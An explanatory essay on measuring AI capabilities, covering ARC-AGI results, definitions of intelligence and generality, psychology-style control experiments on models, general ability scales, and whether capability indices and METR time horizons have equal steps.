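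The human standard on these puzzles is higher than a typical person's score. On the first version, two testers scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, mentions an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Language models did poorly on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. By a later estimate, that run cost about $200 a task. In March 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. IntuitionLabs reports that no system on the early leaderboards scored above 5%, but that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December 2025.

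ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest in which programs must solve hidden puzzles offline with little computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a task. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the contest budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which used copies of a freely available language model, each writing and testing programs to transform the puzzle grids.

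The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The best language model scored 0.51% at launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July.

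Some of the low scores came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan.

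ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning. In the table, the results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
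| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra does far better with its own adapter than either model does without one. ARC Prize reports the cost of a complete run, not of each game. GPT-6 Astra's two runs in the table cost about $26,000 and $19,000. In the standard setup, medium reasoning cost more ($48,000) and scored lower (38.6%) because the model needed more moves to solve the games.

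Researchers disagree about whether a measure of intelligence should include efficiency. On its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize treats efficient use of resources as part of true intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Either way, cost affects how dangerous an ability is, because far more people can afford it at 42 cents per use than at $200.

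### What the ARC scores show

The contest puzzles were hidden, so the high scores show that AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples. The scores don't show whether the systems find the rule the designer intended. On ARC-AGI-3, AI systems can also explore and plan efficiently. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The scores don't show that these systems learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's sense, because ARC Prize counts correct answers, actions and running costs, but not P or E. The program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) has no neural network. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 a task, using pattern-matchers that its makers built in. A language model might get the same score through vast training.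 Chollet's formula would count the program's advantage under P and the language model's mostly under E, but their ARC scores would be the same.

Experience with the test is also hard to exclude. ARC gives its grids to language models as numbers, and some models have named the right colours for those numbers in their reasoning without being told them. This suggests that ARC puzzles were in the training data. Vakde limits experience in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* by training a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. The model solves 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but 7% of ARC-AGI-2, so there is a lot of room for progress in learning from little data.

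Low scores did not show that a model was safe. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.78%. Even an exact measure of learning efficiency could miss danger, because a system that can design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether it needed many documents or few to learn how. But efficiency matters when developers try to make a model safer by removing hazardous material from its training data, because a model that learns quickly could fill the gap from a few documents that a user supplies.

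Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) criticize ARC in *On the Measure of a Model*, arguing that success on intelligence benchmarks is a poor guide to practical usefulness. For example, models' ARC scores followed a different pattern from people's ratings of the models' answers. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead, defined as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from some range of tasks. This definition requires neither a permanent list of important tasks nor a hidden trait called intelligence.

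They illustrate the idea with three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for good average performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" but finds that the sports' demands are incompatible. The example assumes much of what it is meant to prove, because the third engineer could also succeed if the sports had a lot in common, as the correlations between AI benchmarks suggest many tasks do.

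Expected performance is easy to estimate, since testers can sample tasks and average the results. But someone again has to choose weights, this time by deciding how often each kind of task comes up. A hospital or software company can count its own tasks, but each would then get its own ranking of models. The average may also barely change when a model gains a dangerous ability. If cyberattacks make up 1% of the tasks, going from failing at all of them to succeeding at all of them raises a model's score by only one point out of a hundred.

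Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, generality, because two models with the same average can fail at different levels of difficulty. They plot the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h and calculate its spread, S, from S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h)dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. Generality is 1/S. A model that handles all the easier tasks and fails all the harder ones should have a smaller spread than one whose successes are scattered.

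However, S also grows with ability. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a generality of about 1.22 by this formula, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has about 0.11, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. The measure can help compare models of similar ability, but it isn't enough by itself, because it could fall as models become more dangerous.

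In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) proposes keeping the word "intelligence" and improving its definition. Chen judges candidates by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but too far from what people mean by the word. After comparing six existing definitions, Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. Someone who correctly forecasts rain but goes out without an umbrella has shown only the first part of this ability.

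Prediction is easier to measure, because testers can compare forecasts with what happens. It is also the part that remains valid when the reference machine changes. The ability to benefit is more closely related to danger, since a system that foresees a weakness in a bank's defences can exploit it only if it can act on the forecast. But to measure benefit, testers have to define what is good for the system, and for a language model this raises the same difficulty as Yudkowsky's ranking of outcomes.

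## The view that AI systems should be tested as animals and infants are

Even with a good general definition of intelligence, testers would have to work out what a particular system can do and why it succeeds or fails. Psychologists have more than a century of practice at this with animals and infants, who can't explain what they know. A language model can generate a description of its own abilities, but because it was trained on people's writing, the description may resemble a person's whether or not it is true.

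Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued for borrowing the psychologists' methods in a lecture at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2025. People often call language models "alien intelligences", and in Mitchell's view the right response to something alien is better experiments. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles:

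1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments that could reveal a different explanation.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a success.
5. Distinguish performance on a test from the underlying competence.
6. Study failures, and publish negative results.

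Mitchell illustrated the tendency to see human traits in nonhumans with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in a monkey the same expression signals terror, and the robot's smile is a programmed movement.

### Clever Hans

The classic control experiments were done on Clever Hans, a horse in Germany hailed in 1904 as "the first thinking animal". Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected that the trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent. An official study that year concluded that the abilities were genuine.

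The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for small, involuntary changes in people's expressions that showed when to stop tapping, and he could still spot them when Pfungst tried to suppress them. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* adds that Hans also used head jerks and the way people held their bodies. Some animal researchers now use apparatus that limits contact between the animal and the experimenter. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that journals still published experiments without proper controls for such cues.

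Hans's score alone could not have shown whether he was doing arithmetic or reading faces, and AI systems can also pass tests by relying on cues other than the ones intended. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training images. Testing the network on photographs of the same lesions with and without a ruler would check for this, as hiding the questioner's face did for Hans.

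### Helpers and hinderers

Control experiments can take a long time to settle a question. In 2007, the psychologists Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a puppet scene in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and failed. In one episode a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for either shape, nearly all of them chose the helper. Further experiments suggested that the infants weren't just drawn to upward movement, so the researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

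In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top with the triangle's help, but not when the square pushed it down. They restaged the scene, varying when the circle bounced. The infants tended to choose whichever puppet had appeared with the bouncing, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both episodes. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments indicating that infants prefer the helper if the climber gazes towards its goal. In Scarf's version, the infants might not have realised that the circle was trying to get anywhere.

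Later attempts to repeat the original result mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found no significant preference in a much larger replication across 37 laboratories. This was strong evidence against the original claim, but *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference in a different scene, measured by where infants looked instead of where they reached.

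Researchers now know that bouncing, gaze and the choice between looking and reaching may all affect the result. Mitchell says this kind of exchange is common in psychology but rare in AI, where most studies report only a model's accuracy on a benchmark.

### Right answers and unintended rules

Mitchell's group examined how AI systems get their scores on ARC's coloured-grid puzzles, using ConceptARC, a simpler set built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced these puzzles, people did far better than machines. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was slightly ahead, with 76% correct compared with 73% for people.

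Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve each puzzle and state its rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude gave the correct answer, but its rule was to find the values that appeared least often and take the second smallest. The models received the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour, so Claude could rank the values by size, which someone looking at the colours couldn't do.

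According to Mitchell's summary, models that answered correctly stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%. In the paper's figures, the stated rule was unintended or wrong for 27% of right answers from o3 and Gemini, 19% from Claude and 7% from people. For another 19% of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, and Mitchell's 90% seems to leave these out. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, people would have stated the intended rule only 74% of the time, about as often as the models. The true gap between people and models is probably much larger than that, because an unclear description doesn't usually mean a wrong idea, but it is less certain than Mitchell's round numbers make it seem.

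The rule a model states may also not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the stated rule matched the model's answer in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether the answer was right or wrong. However, when each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall percentages hardly changed.

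*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency in another way. The original puzzles had been public since 2023, so models might have trained on them. Mondorf and colleagues therefore wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

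Requiring all ten grids to be right is strict, since a solver that understood every rule but got 10% of grids wrong would complete only about 35% of the puzzles. Still, a benchmark with one grid per puzzle would not have revealed how often the model failed to apply a rule it had apparently found. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and Beger and colleagues' models date from 2025, so neither study shows how today's leading systems would do.

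Mondorf and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside the models. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer represents a puzzle as a long list of numbers. In 73% of comparisons in a middle layer of Qwen3.5-27B, a puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle needing the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to that of a puzzle needing a different one. Chance would give 50%. For puzzles that shared one of the benchmark's 16 concepts, the figure was 65%. The model therefore seems to group puzzles meaningfully, though not mainly by the designers' concepts. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that it uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

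Mistakes can also provide evidence about mechanisms. Mitchell cites *Embers of autoregression*, a study which found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was text it was less likely to have seen in training, even when the tasks were otherwise equivalent. People don't usually find a sum harder because its answer is rarely written down, but this pattern makes sense for a system that first learned to predict text.

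### Competence and performance

A student can pass an exam by cheating, or know the subject well and fail because of anxiety. Psychologists describe both cases by distinguishing performance from competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In these terms, testers use elicitation to bring performance up to competence.

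In the best-known example from developmental psychology, Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think that infants do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

Language models can also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank tested whether small models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, and they also asked the models which sentence was better. The models often did worse when asked, because answering required an extra skill that the researchers didn't want to measure, making explicit judgments about grammar.

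Too little computation can also hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps, the model's top answer was "jars". With more steps, it gave the correct answer, "glow sticks".

Accuracy understated the models' abstract reasoning when Beger and colleagues gave them ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, whereas it had overstated their reasoning when the puzzles were given as numbers. With pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29%, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini answered 6% correctly and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could describe the change but not draw the result.

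### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Testers show anthropomorphic bias when they credit a system with human abilities on weak evidence, as Hans's admirers did. They show the opposite, anthropocentric bias, when they judge a system by human standards without good reason, and so deny that it has an ability because it lacks the human version. Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers guard mainly against the first bias, often asking whether a model passed a test without the competence the test is meant to measure, but seldom whether a model failed despite having that competence.

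It can be hard to tell whether a model fails a test because it lacks the ability being tested, as a dispute about analogies shows. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, which suggested that they relied on familiar sequences and had no general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the results showed a weakness in counting, because a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly unless they could run code.

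Both sides could be partly right. A model that can draw the analogy when given a counting tool has some competence at analogies, but someone who uses it without the tool will still get wrong answers. Researchers can address this by reporting results both with and without the tool.

Comparing AI systems with animals or people can mislead, because the animals or people may get help that the machine doesn't. One study found that people beat language models at understanding sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

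The comparison of bees with a vision model, which borrowed its task from an animal experiment, has this weakness too. The model chose the right category more often than the bees did, which shows that it can do this kind of task but not which of the two is better at it, because they had different pictures, training and numbers of options. Animal psychologists try to avoid such mismatches by designing "species-fair" comparisons.

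Anthropocentric bias also includes what Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system lacks a real ability if its method differs from the human one. They propose judging a method by how general it is. By that standard, a system that looks up sums in a table is not competent at addition, but a system whose algorithm works for all sums is, even if no person adds that way.

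This test helps to interpret the unintended rules in ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect, and some might be general. Claude's rule about the second smallest value is not general, because it depends on which number stands for which colour. Renumbering the colours would change the rule's answer without changing the puzzle. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments on the ARC-AGI puzzles indicating that models rely too much on the standard numbering. They also concede that nobody has given people the puzzles as numbers, so people might take some of the same shortcuts.

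### Common scales for many kinds of mind

Experiments like these examine one ability at a time, but developers also need an overview. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has long worked on measuring people, other animals and AI systems within one framework. In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), he argues that the animal kingdom offers no gold standard of intelligence, and that intelligence is better understood as a collection of behavioural features. On this approach, testers should measure the features separately and compare profiles. He argues that the comparison matters for safety because people can't say much about the dangers of superintelligence if they can't measure intelligence.

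Hernández-Orallo also worked on the most developed version of this idea, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). It rates tasks on 18 scales, according to what they demand of whoever attempts them. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. The time scale follows the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so METR's measure of difficulty is one of the 18 demands.

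Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for every level. One illustration is the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A child who understands false beliefs will expect Sally to look in the basket and say so. The test might rate 4 on the scale for modelling other minds and 0 on the scale for reasoning about quantities.

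Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings closely matched those that five people agreed on. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't demand more of anything else. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

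The resulting profile can explain a failure. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2. Unlike scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, these ability levels don't depend on how other models did.

Across the 15 models, how much a model knew depended mostly on its size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic, mathematics and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks are badly targeted. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on several other abilities.

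To test whether the scales could predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model, using only each question's ratings and how easy its answer was to guess. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

| Questions to predict | From the ratings | From a language model trained on the text |
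|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The program's score fell to 0.75 on questions from entirely new benchmarks, and the methods that used the text of the questions did much worse. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, says the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably the program's score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of predictions that were right.

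A score of 0.75 is useful but still leaves many surprises. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the error to faulty questions and grading, and to combinations of demands that their set hardly covered. Some may also reflect strengths and weaknesses that no scale based on human concepts can capture. Zhou and colleagues did leave out human categories that are of little use for understanding machines, such as working memory and processing speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues include in their ten categories.

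Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as impossible to saturate because they have no upper limit, but their set of questions does have one. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, answered 84% correctly, and few questions reached level 5. To find the level at which such a model's success rate would fall to half, they had to extend the curve beyond the questions by assuming that every model would fail at level 20. Someone would have to write much harder questions and describe the levels above 5 before the scales could reliably separate today's leading models.

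### Whether careful testing is too slow

The helper-and-hinderer debate was still open after 17 years, but AI developers replace their best models every few months. When Beger and colleagues published their results for o3 in October 2025, OpenAI had already released GPT-5. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a series of experiments and replies.

Mitchell reports that researchers are often told their negative results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. Mitchell replies that science becomes hard to do when people use speculation about the future to reject studies of the present. That is a good defence of the studies, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge a model released last week.

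A better reply is that methods last longer than models. Once researchers know that models may exploit the numbers that stand for colours, they can renumber the colours in every later test. AI systems are also much easier to test than infants. Lucca and colleagues needed 37 laboratories to repeat one experiment on a large scale, but a tester can run the same model on thousands of variations in a day, and it won't get tired or remember the previous trial.

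Much of the work can also be automated. The program that Mondorf and colleagues wrote can produce new puzzles whenever the old ones leak into training data. With the general scales, the questions need rating only once, and fitting the predictor for a new model takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose smaller sets of questions, which further reduces the computation needed for testing.

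The most important step in the infant studies, noticing the bounce, is harder to automate. Beger and colleagues classified thousands of rules by hand and say this would be difficult for larger sets. Testers can produce an ability profile for every new model, but for now they will probably have to reserve the slow experiments for the claims that would do the most harm if wrong.

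## Are equal steps on a capability scale equal steps in ability?

Testers may know which abilities a model has without knowing how much it has improved. News reports often give a figure for the improvement. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting twice as good roughly every seven months, because METR had found time horizons doubling at about that rate. The newsletter Understanding AI divided GPT-5's time horizon of about three hours by GPT-2's of about two seconds and suggested that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". Researchers also make claims about how much models have improved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

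Calling an AI "twice as good" requires a scale with a true zero, and calling progress "twice as fast" requires one with equal steps. Lewis argues that AI capability has neither. Every available measure is related to capability, but the same gain in score could mean a large gain in capability at one point on the scale and a tiny one at another. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all of its usefulness comes from the last 1%. In science, a system that made breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts would already be transformative, and raising the rate further might matter less.

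### Where the index gets its steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its equal steps from the logistic curve, which converts the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score. If a benchmark has a slope of 1, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are each one unit of capability apart. With a straight line instead, those three gains would be in proportion to 23, 15 and 7, so the last would count for less than a third as much as the first. Lewis points out that in the paper behind the index, both versions fitted almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores.

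Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess ratings used to be based on the assumption that players' performances follow a bell curve, but weak players beat strong ones more often than that would produce, so the rating system switched to the logistic curve. The two curves differ mainly at the extremes, however, and AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to show which one fits better.

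Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve changes the broad picture much. Index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks similar. But rank is a bad unit of progress because it depends on how often companies release models. The top rank rises by one if a company releases a much better model in one step, but by 100 if it reaches the same model through 100 small upgrades.

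Benchmarks can distort the index in a similar way, because people design them to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark separated models that were closer together in ability, scores could keep rising as quickly as before. The index corrects for this with a slope estimated for each benchmark, but this works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

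Educational testers have had this problem when linking tests for different ages. Children's progress seems to speed up or slow down through school depending on the method, and the data do little to show which is right. Those testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the index has a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models, most of them tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

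It would help with part of the problem if every benchmark had the same slope. One unit of capability would then always multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, just as a 100-point lead in chess ratings gives the same odds of winning at any level. That would be a real unit, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions. Even in chess, the odds of winning don't quite match what people mean by skill. The best programs never lose to a human, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess, since they win largely by avoiding mistakes.

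### The acceleration of 2024

Whether the index has equal steps matters for the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four metrics, including the general index and time horizons, and finds the acceleration in three of them. It finds that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Within a few months, developers started letting models use more computation per answer, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and having models write out their reasoning.

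Many new benchmarks also appeared around this time, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis suggests that they tilted the index towards the new models' strengths. As a simplified example, suppose models' reasoning improves by a steady 6 units a year and their other abilities by a steady 2. If reasoning grows from a quarter of the tests to three quarters, the average goes from rising 3 units a year to rising 5. Progress would seem to have sped up by two thirds, though no ability was improving faster.

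Lewis thinks time horizons could share the same distortion, so they may not independently confirm the acceleration. METR's task suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and a long task resembles a chain of short ones. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a chain of 50 steps only about 8% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it will complete the chain about 61% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like a sudden acceleration once models have mastered the short tasks and the longer ones begin to determine their scores. The rapid gain on long tasks would be real, but it would not show that the underlying improvement had sped up.

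Lewis found some signs of both effects. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and progress on METR's suite speeds up at about the point where the short tasks run out. Counting every short task that Claude Opus 4.6 failed as a pass lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

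Lewis calls this explanation of the 2024 acceleration far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the benchmarks had become sharper and the index had corrected for it properly. Very easy and very hard benchmarks may have low slopes simply because most models score near the top or bottom. The 2024 cut-off was arbitrary, and Lewis had to look up some benchmarks' release dates by hand.

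Only the metric based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks shows no acceleration, and both accounts can explain why. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. On Lewis's account, WeirdML should be less prone to the distortion because it is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope. A better test would give old and new models the same wide range of unsaturated tasks, but tasks easy enough to separate the old models are usually too easy for the new ones.

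### From 293 minutes to 719

Unlike the index, the time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit. But it is hard to believe that equal steps in the horizon are equal steps in ability. Lewis uses a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (slightly below METR's January figure of 320) and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained between these two versions would represent more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

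Lewis concedes that this example may be unfair, because measurements near the top of METR's suite are very uncertain, and at an 80% success rate the same step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the problem arises with any steady exponential. A quantity that doubles every six months grows more in its latest seven months than in all the time before. Adjusting for the messiness of real work doesn't solve the problem if it only multiplies every horizon by the same factor.

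On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, the proportions are more plausible. The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 steps, and the rise from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5 is about 13. The reason Lewis gives for using this scale is that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty.

Suppose each added unit of difficulty makes a task take people three times as long. Tasks at four successive levels might take 10 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour and a half, and four and a half hours. A system that masters one more level each year would triple its horizon each year, even though its ability rises at a constant rate. Its horizon would grow exponentially only because the time people take grows exponentially with difficulty.

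Research on people gives this some support. The logarithms of completion times, from reaction tests to untimed online exams, tend to follow a bell curve, and more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. Lewis also found that a model's horizon doubles for about every 6 percentage points it gains on METR's suite. If two programmers solved 50% and 56% of the tasks, few people would conclude that the second was twice as able.

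The argument does not show that the logarithm is the correct scale. Someone who pays for work by the hour could reasonably treat hours as the real quantity and test scores as a compressed version of it. Time also does not measure some kinds of difficulty. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, host Daniel Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a few minutes for people who can do it, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR wanted to leave out the expertise a task requires and measure something closer to the number of actions it involves.

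### Converting minutes into difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 using 26 AI systems' results on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the log of task length with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They used the same curve for every system and did not allow it to fall as tasks got longer.

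The curve was close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were, on average, about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On groups of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fitting, the flexible curve predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these systems' corrected horizons fell outside METR's original margins of error.

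They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they shifted and stretched these abilities to fit METR's logarithmic chart, the abilities matched the chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's published horizons were closer to these abilities than to the corrected horizons. This supports part of Lewis's proposal, because exponential growth on METR's chart then corresponds to roughly straight-line growth in ability on the suite. But the ability scale is logistic, so equal steps on it are equal changes in the log-odds of completing a task, and it has the same limitation as the index.

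Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in their data. The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other fields. METR found only a low correlation between that time and AI success on tasks that involved understanding videos.

### Prediction error as a unit

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is another measure, and it needs neither a benchmark nor a human worker. Before developers train a language model to answer questions, they train it to predict text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, finds the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The pretraining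 loss is the average of this value over all tokens. A probability of 10% on the right token gives a loss of 2.30, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives 0. The loss therefore has a true zero and a fixed unit.

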